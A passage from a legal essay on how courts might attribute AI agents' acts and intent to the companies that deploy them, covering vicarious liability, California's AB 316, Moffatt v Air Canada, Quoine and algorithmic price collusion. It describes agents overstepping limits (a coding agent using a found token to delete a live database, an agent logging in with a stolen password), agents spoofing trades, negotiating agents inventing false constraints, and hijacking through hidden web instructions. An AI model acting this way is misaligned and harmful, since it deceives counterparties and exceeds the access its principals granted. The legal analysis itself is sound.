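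The doctrine works well against a treasurer who deliberately sets the trading agent to spoof. As in *R v Michael*, it wouldn't matter that the treasurer didn't predict which orders the agent would place, or when. The doctrine would work equally well against the executive in Glad's example who uses a model to disguise a price-fixing scheme.

The doctrine doesn't help against the treasurer who only wanted a decent return, because it attributes the act only to someone with a guilty state of mind. The Code requires the person behind the act to have the state of mind for the offence, and the federal statute requires that person to act wilfully.

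### The agent as an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it didn't know about the wrongs and chose and supervised the employees carefully. Applying this doctrine to AI agents is attractive because the claimant wouldn't need to prove that any manager was at fault.

In *AI and Liability*, Bruce Schneier (2026), who writes about computer security, argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. A company would be liable for the mistakes of people it hired to write summaries, and it would be bound by contracts an employee signed in its name. If it could escape liability by using software, it would have a strong reason, beyond the lower cost, to replace its writers, lawyers and doctors.

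That is a good reason to want vicarious liability for AI agents, but the existing rule doesn't quite cover them. It passes an employee's wrong on to the employer, so the employee must have committed one. A driver who carelessly knocks down a cyclist, for example, has broken a duty to take care. Software owes no duties and can't be sued, so there is no wrong to pass on. A court could get round this by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong and, if so, holding the deployer liable. That test is workable, but it would be new, and stricter than negligence, because a deployer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still be liable.

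Unlike a program, an employee also has a mind, and courts have rules for deciding when what the employee knew counts as what the company knew. The tool rule treats the agent as having no mind. Ferguson insists that agents have no will, which makes it easy to say that the agent's spoofing was Calder's. But if he is right, the agent has no intent that a court could attribute to Calder along with the orders.

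### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Vicarious liability covers only acts within the *scope of employment*, roughly the work the employee was there to do. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, asked whether the owners of a "rogue" AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. Calder could make this claim about its operations agent, because it asked the agent for a shipment and not for a break-in.

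An employer usually can't avoid liability for an employee's act by showing that it had forbidden the act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct other buses. A driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus anyway and caused a crash. The company could still be liable because the driver had been doing his job, though badly and in a forbidden way. If that reasoning applies to AI agents, an instruction to obey the law, like the one in Peterson and Nolette's hospital example, doesn't put an agent's unlawful acts outside the scope of its work.

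For an AI agent, a court could define scope by the agent's instructions, by the access it had or by the goal it was pursuing. These can give different answers. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. This took about nine seconds. The agent had broken its written safety rules, but it had never gone beyond the access that the company had left within its reach. An instructions test would therefore put the deletion outside the agent's scope, and an access test would put it inside. (PocketOS was both deployer and victim, so nobody needed to settle the point.)

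Calder gave its agent the old emails but had no authority to give it access to the supplier's warehouse system. A test based on access would therefore put the login outside the agent's scope, which seems perverse. The conduct is wrongful because the agent entered a system without permission, so the test would release deployers in the cases where attribution matters most.

The agent's goal is a better guide. American courts generally treat an employee's conduct as outside the job only when it serves no purpose of the employer, such as when a driver takes the company van to visit a friend. Calder's agent logged in to get the shipment out by Friday, as Calder had asked, so it was serving Calder's purpose. The case is harder when an outsider has hijacked the agent, for instance by hiding instructions on a web page that it reads. If the agent then logs in to the warehouse to steal something for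 the outsider, it is no longer doing Calder's work in any ordinary sense, although Calder may have been careless in leaving it open to hijacking.

### The plea that the AI acted on its own

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral in 2022, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy required him to apply before the flight, and the airline refused to pay. It also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

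The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held, in a passage the Assembly committee reproduces, that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt received $812.02 in damages and fees. In June 2026, a German court ruled similarly on the AI summaries in Google's search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users can check the summaries themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

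*Moffatt* is a small case from a tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and people now cite it for more than it decided. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving somebody false information without taking reasonable care to make sure it's true. Once the tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as Air Canada's own, the only remaining question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Moffatt didn't have to show that anybody there knew what the chatbot had told him. If he had alleged fraud, he would also have had to prove that the airline meant to deceive him or didn't care whether it did, and the tribunal's finding that the chatbot wasn't a separate entity wouldn't have proved that.

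British regulators take much the same position as the tribunal. Four of them, responsible for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications, cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, sets out how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents and the work each regulator is doing.

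The DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* records the view of Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority that using AI doesn't change a firm's legal obligations, and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do. Claw Times, citing a report by the accountants' body ICAEW, quotes the DRCF as saying that the deploying organisation "remains legally responsible for compliance" however autonomous the agent is.

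The DRCF reaches this result using the vocabulary Ferguson rejects. Its *The Future of Agentic AI* treats agentic AI as more than a tool because it acts for its users, so the choice of word apparently makes very little difference to the result. The regulators also see difficulties that a general statement of responsibility doesn't remove. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports their view that autonomous systems are making liability, consent and user control less clear.

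Some of that blurring arises because one act can be attributed to several parties. Brinsa describes an agent handling a customer's complaint. An employee wanted a draft reply, the deployer had connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer had set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent emails private information to a stranger, no single instruction explains what happened. Even if the company and not the software is responsible, a court must still decide which company is liable, or how to divide liability between them.

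### California's AB 316

California has also rejected Air Canada's argument, by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused a harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect its surroundings, which includes all three of Calder's agents.

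The statute refers to plaintiffs and harm to them, so it doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions. The Assembly committee described it as applying to any civil action, but as a state law it doesn't change what a claimant must prove under federal antitrust or securities statutes. It also expressly allows the defendant to present any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

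Those exceptions closely follow an objection from business groups. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), written for a June hearing, quotes the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Both groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The version before the committee contained none of the exceptions, but the enacted version names all three subjects.

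Suppose the supplier sues Calder in California for negligence over a day's lost sales, worth $50,000. Calder can't defend itself by saying that the agent broke in by itself. But it can still show that the supplier had planned to shut the system down that Monday for maintenance, in which case the login didn't cause the loss. It can also argue that no reasonable wholesaler would have expected an ordering agent to use a stranger's password, and that the supplier was careless to send a working password by email and never change it. If a jury put 30 per cent of the fault on the supplier, Calder would owe $35,000. Calder presumably can't ask the jury to assign a share to the agent, because the agent isn't a person or entity.

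The banned plea is hard to separate from the permitted evidence on foreseeability, because lawyers can often present the same facts as either. In May 2025, the Assembly committee quoted a colleague's analysis that defendants might argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The final text nevertheless seems to allow that argument. On the most sensible reading, Calder can use the agent's independence as evidence of what a careful deployer could have expected, but can't argue that the agent was a separate wrongdoer whose act came between Calder's conduct and the harm.

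The statute may change little. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defense that an AI acted autonomously, and the Assembly committee thought it unlikely to succeed. One of the bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, argued that without the bill, victims could wait through decades of litigation to learn whether the defense works. That is a reasonable justification for a modest law, since a defendant can no longer spend years testing the defense or rely on simply telling a jury that the software acted on its own.

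### Why losing a defence doesn't prove the claim

An *element* of a claim is something the claimant must prove to win. An *affirmative defence* is a reason for the defendant to win even if the claimant proves every element. For example, someone who admits hitting another person may still win because they acted in self-defence. Suppose the elements of a claim are an act, a harm and an intent to deceive. A claimant who proves the act and the harm but not the intent loses even if the defendant raises no defence, so taking a defence away from the defendant wouldn't change the result.

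TechNet warned that AB 316 risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not alter the basis for liability, and the Senate committee wrote that plaintiffs must still establish all the elements of their claims. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said that it didn't make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove.

A deployer can therefore accept that the act was its own but deny that any of its people had the state of mind the claimant must prove. AB 316's list of permitted arguments doesn't include this one. The list preserves other affirmative defences, but denying an element of a claim isn't an affirmative defence. A claimant could argue that evidence of how the agent found its strategy unaided amounts to the plea the statute bans. That argument should fail, because a defendant who uses the evidence to show that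 nobody intended to deceive isn't claiming that the AI, instead of the company, caused the harm. An express provision would make this clearer. The Assembly committee asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, defamation and discrimination, would apply to harm from AI, but left the question open.

Calder has no reason to deny that the pricing agent's act was its own. The $12 price was on its website and its customers paid it. But the usual federal charge against price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors, and attributing the price to Calder doesn't prove one. Even if a court attributes each company's pricing to that company, it still needs evidence that the two agreed, rather than each setting its own price while watching the other. Supporters of AB 316 listed price collusion among the harms that AI can cause, but a clinic suing under California's antitrust law would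 also have to prove that the companies had combined in some way.

The trading agent's orders went out through Calder's account, so they are just as plainly Calder's own. A manipulation claim will usually also require scienter, and on the original facts nobody at Calder knew that the orders were misleading. Calder's best course is probably to admit at once that the orders were its own and contest scienter. Claiming that the agent acted alone would gain Calder nothing and would resemble Air Canada's failed argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

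Whether Calder is liable for the operations agent's login depends on the claim. In negligence, once the login counts as Calder's conduct, the supplier need only show a lack of reasonable care and a foreseeable loss. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, as Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan. A Calder employee who typed in the stolen password would have met that requirement. When the agent does it, the access may count as Calder's, but the required intention is missing.

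Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns of this kind of gap, in which an agent does what would be criminal if a person did it and current law might hold nobody liable. His warning fits the hacking charge but is too broad for the warehouse, where the supplier can still sue for negligence. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports his warning, also describes two proposals in Congress that would change what a claimant has to prove. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Both are aimed at the company that built Calder's agent, not at Calder.

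## Whether anyone else's knowledge counts as the deployer's

On the original facts, nobody in charge at Calder knew about the spoofing, but a clerk might have noticed something odd in the account, or an engineer at the developer might have seen the agent spoof during testing. The order log was on Calder's server the whole time, and the agent chose the orders. A claimant who can't prove that the treasurer knew will argue that one of these facts is enough to treat Calder as having known.

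### A single employee

A company can know something only through a rule that treats somebody's knowledge as its own. Agency law calls this *imputation*. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a company has notice of a fact that an employee knows if the fact is material to that employee's duties. Suppose a clerk who checks Calder's trading account every evening works out that the agent is spoofing and tells nobody. For most civil purposes, Calder is treated as knowing it, because watching that account is the clerk's job. Calder would not be treated as knowing it if the only employee who had heard was a forklift driver, whose duties have nothing to do with trading. The law makes an exception for employees who are working against the company, such as a clerk who keeps quiet because he is stealing from the account.

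US federal criminal law can treat employees' intent as the company's. The Supreme Court did so in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), when it upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had paid. English law has traditionally been narrower. Under its identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" has one. Parliament extended this to senior managers for economic crimes in 2023, but a junior clerk's knowledge still wouldn't count.

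The clerk's knowledge also creates a difficulty that doesn't arise with human traders. A trader who spoofs places the orders and knows what they are for. At Calder, software places the orders, and the person who knows what they are for is a clerk who may have no power to stop it. A civil court can attribute the orders and the knowledge to Calder separately, but a criminal court would probably want somebody who knew and could have switched the agent off, because otherwise no person at Calder has knowingly done anything wrong.

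### Several employees pooled together

Now suppose no single employee knows enough. The clerk has noticed that the agent cancels nearly all of its large bids. A colleague who deals with the broker knows that the agent usually sells shares just before it cancels. An engineer knows that the agent has learned which orders move prices. None of them suspects anything, because each fact is innocent by itself, but together the facts describe spoofing.

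The *collective knowledge* doctrine would let a court add these facts up. It comes mainly from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank reported none of these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because "Corporations compartmentalize knowledge" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026), so a company's knowledge is the total of what is in the compartments.

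This makes sense up to a point, because a company that splits a job among three people shouldn't be treated as knowing less than one that gives the whole job to one person. But other courts have resisted taking it further. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest while it advised the nuclear regulator. The trial judge allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew, and a federal appeals court held that this was an error. It objected that a claimant could establish a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who had never spoken to each other. The statute in that case already covered deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the government had another way to pursue a company that kept its staff uninformed.

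Courts have been even more reluctant to pool intent. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal trial court accepted that employees' knowledge could be added together but said that their specific intent could not. Pooling knowledge might therefore establish that Calder knew what orders its agent was placing, but not that Calder meant to deceive anybody. If no one at Calder has looked at the orders, there is also no human knowledge of them to pool.

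### The programmer

The fullest judicial discussion of whose knowledge counts when software acts is in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded through a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. In April 2017 the program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

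Quoine had itself caused the problem by changing some passwords without updating the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange, so the exchange ran short of orders. Its software then treated two customers who were trading with borrowed ether as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. Boonen had given his program a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for times when it found too few other orders to work from. That was now the best price on offer, and thirteen trades went through at or just below it.

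Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*, which makes a contract void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Singapore law also allows a court to set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably. Either way, the court had to decide what B2C2 knew when two programs were trading and no human at B2C2 was watching.

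Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's knowledge. Both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and B2C2's did only what Boonen had written it to do. The Singapore Court of Appeal therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from such mistakes. He was not trying to profit from them; he had chosen the price mostly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know about this mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". Quoine lost on the contract claim.

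This test is less generous to programmers than it sounds. A programmer need only have had the relevant type of mistake in mind, not the particular one that occurred. Knowledge also counts if the person running the program learns of the mistake after the program is written but before the contract is made, and leaves the program running to take advantage. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, but by then the trades had already happened.

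Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that this email should have decided the case. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the programs were doing. In his view, any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 did, so he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority found his approach artificial because the parties had chosen to trade by program and had given up the chance to look at each deal first.

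### Why the reasoning weakens for a system that learns

A court could ask Boonen why he put the fallback price in his program. But nobody programmed Calder's trading agent to spoof, so a court that works backwards from one of its fake bids finds only a training process and an instruction to make money, which is the problem Bathaee described. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated this problem, saying that the law on knowledge would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

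In *Quoine*, Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had written the rule that produced the trades. Determinism is the wrong test for whether the case applies to a program. An engineer can make a trained model as deterministic as Boonen's program by freezing it and removing the randomness from its output, so that the same input always produces the same output. The model's developer may still have no idea that it spoofs.

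The majority's rule about later knowledge transfers best to AI agents, because it covers a treasurer who discovers the spoofing and leaves the agent running, regardless of how the agent learned to spoof.

Mance's test would also be easy to apply to Calder, since an experienced trader who saw the order log would probably recognise the pattern. But Mance was deciding whether B2C2 could keep a windfall. Asking what somebody would have thought is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a poor way to decide whether somebody deserves punishment. Mance supported his view by citing the rule that courts judge a defendant's honesty by an objective standard. Even under that rule, a court first establishes what the defendant actually knew.

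*Quoine* also left open what happens when the programmer works for another company. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so treating his knowledge as B2C2's was uncontroversial. Calder, however, licenses its agent from a developer. If the developer's engineers saw the agent spoof in testing and said nothing, attributing their knowledge to Calder would punish a customer for what its supplier had concealed. Ordinary agency law avoids this problem because a developer that sells a licence acts for itself. If Calder also pays the developer to monitor the agent's trades for signs of manipulation, the developer does that work for Calder, and there is a good argument for imputing to Calder what it learns. An awkward result is that hiring a monitor increases what a company is treated as knowing.

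### The company's systems

In *Systems Intentionality*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant (2024) proposes that companies manifest their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they actually follow, so a court would not need to find a person who knew. In *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, she presents this as a departure from the identification doctrine and other approaches that depend on individuals. For example, if a lender's procedures reliably charge dead customers for advice, a court could treat the lender as intending those charges without finding a manager who wanted them.

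The High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) supported the model. Productivity Partners ran an online college whose students could pay their fees with government loans. It removed safeguards from its enrolment process, including a follow-up call to new students and a practice of withdrawing inactive students before they owed anything. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, the consumer regulator alleged that the college had claimed and kept about A$54 million for "unwitting or unsuitable" students. The High Court upheld the finding that the college's conduct was unconscionable.

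Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, published within days of the judgment, reports that the court found that companies think and act directly through their systems, and that the implications extend to wrongdoing through AI. That overstates what the court agreed on. Bant's note for the University of Western Australia says only that two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, cited her model in separate opinions. Two others arguably accepted Gordon's reasoning, which would make four. The statute also prohibits conduct that is unconscionable "in all the circumstances" and does not specify a state of mind. Sparke Helmore, another law firm, takes the decision to mean that if a company's system foreseeably created a particular risk, it makes no difference whether the company intended that risk to materialise. On that reading, the college could have lost without any theory of corporate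 intention.

Under the statute, an individual is liable only if "knowingly concerned" in the company's breach. For the individual defendant, a senior manager, this meant knowing the essential facts, but not necessarily knowing that they made the conduct unconscionable.

How much the model would help against Calder depends on what counts as Calder's system. It could be the arrangement people at Calder set up, in which an agent trades for profit and nobody checks its orders. This resembles the college's decision to remove its safeguards, and it suggests that Calder didn't much care how the agent made money, but not that Calder knew about spoofing. The college's managers, by contrast, had removed existing safeguards, so they had good reason to know what would happen without them.

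A court could instead count the agent's own trading pattern as part of the system. If the agent spoofs forty times a day for a year, the court could infer that Calder intends to spoof, because that is what its trading operation does. This is a much bigger step, because the pattern came from the agent and not from any policy that a person adopted. The argument now depends on treating the agent's strategy as Calder's state of mind, rather than on how Calder organised its business.

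### The agent itself

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, warns in *The Extended Corporate Mind* that companies will become increasingly immune to liability as automated systems take over decisions from employees. To prevent this, he argues, the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide (quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*).

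The title echoes a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined a man with memory loss who writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. They argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks.

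The comparison supports only part of Diamantis's proposal. The notebook counts as part of the man's mind because he consults it constantly and trusts it. Nobody at Calder consults the order log, so it is closer to a notebook that he filled in and left in a drawer. A company's servers also hold years of unread email, and if the company counted as knowing everything on them, it would know of every complaint and rumour anyone ever sent it. The proposal is more plausible for information the agent uses. What the agent has learned about how fake bids move prices guides Calder's trading every day, much as the notebook guides the man to the museum.

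Mukherjee and Chang take a more cautious route. They don't want to give software a mind or legal personhood. Under their proposal, a court would use an AI system's observable features as evidence of human fault:

| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | What a court would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The objective that people gave the system |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Its training data, risk scores and logged warnings |
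| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Its safeguards and other design choices |

The first row works well when the goal itself is unlawful. If engineers reward a system for getting round copyright protection, the reward is good evidence of what they wanted. But Calder's agent's goal was to make a profit, which almost every business shares. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a broad goal such as maximising users' engagement "at all costs" may point to recklessness or negligence instead of intent. They also accept that some new behaviour may be hard to trace to any design choice, and learned spoofing could be a good example.

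Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of foresight is more ambitious. If a system had logged a danger, they would charge its developer with constructive knowledge of it, and the more powerful the system's predictions, the more the developer would have to monitor and act on them. They compare this to lawsuits over dangerous products, such as the Ford Pinto, in which the manufacturer's internal risk assessments helped to prove what it knew. The comparison is incomplete, because people at those companies had written or read the assessments, whereas an agent can log a warning that no human ever sees. Mukherjee and Chang would also count what a model has absorbed from its training data, though they leave the limits of this to the courts. A large language model's training data covers spoofing and nearly every other way to break the law, so if that were enough, developers would have constructive knowledge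 of almost any violation.

Even where the proposal works, constructive knowledge won't help a prosecutor who has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent is a legal tool for allocating responsibility. They note that courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies and enforce contracts against people who secretly didn't mean them. In their view, a court can therefore treat software's conduct as intentional where that makes sense for a particular legal purpose, without deciding whether software can really intend anything. A human or company would bear the consequences.

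Two experiments tested whether agents show the kind of behaviour from which courts infer intent in people. In one, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while researchers sabotaged its work with missing software, blocked files and similar faults. Across fifty trials it never swapped the task for an easier one, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded most often when it faced all four kinds of fault at once, apparently because patching could not work and it had to start again with a new approach.

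In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions. This is more relevant to Calder than the server test, because the agents chose a deceptive means to a lawful goal. (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran both experiments with little human steering and also did the preliminary evaluation, so the results would benefit from a human repeating them.)

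Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it showed, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting was. Initiative and persistence are evidence about the agent's behaviour. Opacity isn't evidence of a bad purpose, though it may be a reason to make the deployer disprove one, for example when nobody can explain why the agent cancelled its bids. A risky setting likewise justifies more care, but it doesn't show what anyone was trying to do.

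They don't apply all this to crime. A system might meet the threshold for intent in tort but not in criminal law, and they reject the idea of machine guilt because software can't be meaningfully blamed or punished. For crimes, they consider what the people who deployed the system knew of the risks. That seems right, but they go too far in suggesting that courts may infer wilful blindness when a company declines to test an opaque system. A treasurer who skips the tests to save money, and suspects nothing, isn't wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*.

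### Whether an agent's written reasoning is evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose Calder's trading agent stores this plan on Calder's server: place large bids below the market to suggest demand, sell at the higher price, then cancel the bids. If an employee had written the plan, it would be the most damaging document in the case. Because software wrote it, its value as evidence depends on what the claimant uses it to prove.

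The plan is valuable evidence of what the orders were for because it makes an innocent explanation for the cancellations much less likely. The federal rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, covers statements by people, so it shouldn't exclude the agent's text. The claimant would still have to show that the record is genuine and complete. The text also may not describe the process that produced the orders. A model can write a respectable reason for a trade it would have made anyway, or mention manipulation and then do something else. A court should therefore compare the plan with the orders themselves. If the agent wrote the plan at 10:13 and carried it out exactly at 10:14, the two records support each other.

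The plan's existence doesn't show that any person knew about it. The claimant also needs evidence that somebody read it, such as an access record, or a daily summary that the treasurer opened and approved. Even a brief mention in a summary the treasurer read could be stronger evidence of knowledge than many pages of the log that nobody is shown to have read.

The hardest argument for a defendant to answer is that the plan is corporate knowledge even if nobody read it. If the clerk had written the same words in a file and told no one, the law would impute the clerk's knowledge of the spoofing to Calder. The agent did comparable work and left a better record. But the clerk's knowledge counts as Calder's because the clerk understood what was happening and had a duty to report it, and the file only proves this. An unread plan that no person understood is more like an unopened letter.

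The *Uniform Commercial Code*, a model statute that American states have adopted for sales and other commercial dealings, has a rule that can cover information an organisation has received but nobody has read. Notice takes effect when the person handling the transaction learns of it, or when that person would have learned of it if the organisation had used due diligence, meaning reasonable routines for passing on important information. A court in a civil case could treat the agent's plan the same way. If the agent writes 500 words for each of forty trades a day, no treasurer will read all 20,000 words. But a cheap program could search them for plans to cancel orders and send the results to a person. If a reasonable company would have done this, Calder would have notice from the day the search would have found such a plan.

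This would avoid treating Calder as instantly knowing everything its agent writes. It would also weaken the incentive to choose an agent that writes nothing down. Some incentive would remain, because a company with no record has nothing to search.

### The objection that the company has no such mind

Critics can fairly object that these proposals punish a company for a mind it doesn't have. Gervais and Nay would reply that no company has a mind, and that courts convict companies anyway by using an explicit legal fiction.

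That reply overlooks that the old fiction starts with a guilty person. When a court imputes a trader's intent to a bank, the trader did mean to cheat, and the fiction only transfers that guilt to the employer. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge in a footnote that the existing rules for corporate crime "still presuppose a culpable human agent". Courts have resisted the idea of collective knowledge partly because it strains this requirement, but even there people knew the individual facts. If a court treated the trading agent's strategy as Calder's intent, there would be no person whose guilt could be transferred.

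A bolder answer is that companies are agents in their own right. Some philosophers hold that an organised group can have goals and act on its own picture of the world, even when no member shares them. If so, software that makes a company's decisions could be part of how the company thinks. This may well be the best defence of Diamantis, and it would apply more easily to the agent's trading strategy than to a forgotten email. But a group that can pursue a goal may not be able to understand why it shouldn't, and criminal punishment normally assumes that the defendant could have understood this. Calder could have understood it through its managers if any of them had known what was going on.

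The objection has much less force when the remedy isn't punishment. Suppose the spoofing earned Calder $40,000. Ordering Calder to repay that money to the traders who were misled wouldn't condemn anyone, and its managers' ignorance doesn't give Calder a good claim to keep it. A legislature could reasonably provide that, for this purpose, an agent's strategy counts as the deployer's own. But a conviction for knowingly spoofing would publicly declare that Calder chose to cheat, even though no person there chose the strategy and it came from a program that nobody had checked.

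## Antitrust: proving an agreement when no person agreed

If a clinic sues Calder over the $12 gloves, Calder can admit that the price was its own and still expect to win. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute behind most American price-fixing cases, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that all three require an agreement between at least two independent parties. A company that decides by itself to charge $12, or even $50, has not made such an agreement.

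The rule is hard to apply because the parties don't have to put their agreement into words. Rivals can also keep prices high without agreeing, just by watching and responding to each other. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and it can cost the clinic as much as a secret deal would. Courts treat tacit collusion as lawful, even though a tacit agreement is illegal.

### Why tacit collusion is lawful

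On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, drivers accused four of the nine petrol stations of fixing prices, which averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, a 2026 law review article, Sethi explains why a federal appeals court sided with the stations. Each station could read the others' signs and match a price cut before many drivers had noticed it. A station therefore gained little by cutting its price, and the stations did not need an agreement to keep prices high. The stations argued that they could not be expected to stop posting their prices, and the court agreed.

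To stop this behaviour, a judge would have to ban public prices, which customers need, or set prices, which courts do badly. A judge also cannot order a company to ignore its rivals. If one of a hundred equal sellers doubles its sales, it takes about 1 per cent of each rival's business, and the rivals may hardly notice. With only three sellers, it takes half of each rival's business, and any sensible manager would expect a response.

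Prices also rise together for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of latex. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors refused to give a suburban cinema their new releases. Each had its own reason to refuse, since cinemas in the city centre drew bigger crowds. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour doesn't by itself establish an agreement. Claimants therefore need extra evidence, which lawyers call *plus factors*.

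Two of Sethi's examples suggest what is enough to establish an agreement. At a private dinner for estate agents in the Washington area, the host announced that he was raising his commission from 6 to 7 per cent and didn't care what the others did. Several of them followed, and the courts found a conspiracy although nobody had promised anything. In the airline industry, carriers posted future fare increases in a shared database and postponed them until their rivals matched them. They used fare codes that competitors could interpret but passengers couldn't. A settlement with the government ended the practice. The host and the airlines could have carried on their ordinary business without these signals, whereas a petrol station needs a price sign.

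### Where intent comes in

In a civil case about an agreement, a claimant can win by proving that the agreement harmed competition, whatever anyone intended. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove intent. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), makers of plasterboard had phoned one another to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. The trial judge told the jury to presume that the companies intended any effect on prices. The Supreme Court rejected this instruction, holding that a jury may infer intent from the effects but doesn't have to. If the conduct did restrain competition, it is enough that the defendants knew it probably would. In an ordinary price-fixing case, lower courts generally require proof that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement, but not that the defendant wanted to harm competition.

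Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits attempts to monopolise a market, and a company can violate it alone. In 1982 the president of American Airlines phoned the head of a rival, Braniff, urged him to raise fares by 20 per cent and promised to do the same the next morning. Braniff's head, who had recorded the call, refused. Although there was no agreement, an appeals court allowed the government to pursue American for attempted monopolisation. That offence requires a specific intent to monopolise, anticompetitive conduct and a dangerous probability of success. The recording made intent easy to prove. Calder's agent also invites rivals to keep their prices up, but it does so through its prices, and no person at Calder intended the invitation.

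### What the deployer knows in four scenarios

The competition-law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke divide algorithmic collusion into four scenarios. The deployer's knowledge differs a good deal between them.

| Scenario | How prices rise | What the deployer knows | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Competitors agree on prices and use software to carry out the deal | That there is a deal, and what it is for | Illegal, and often a crime |
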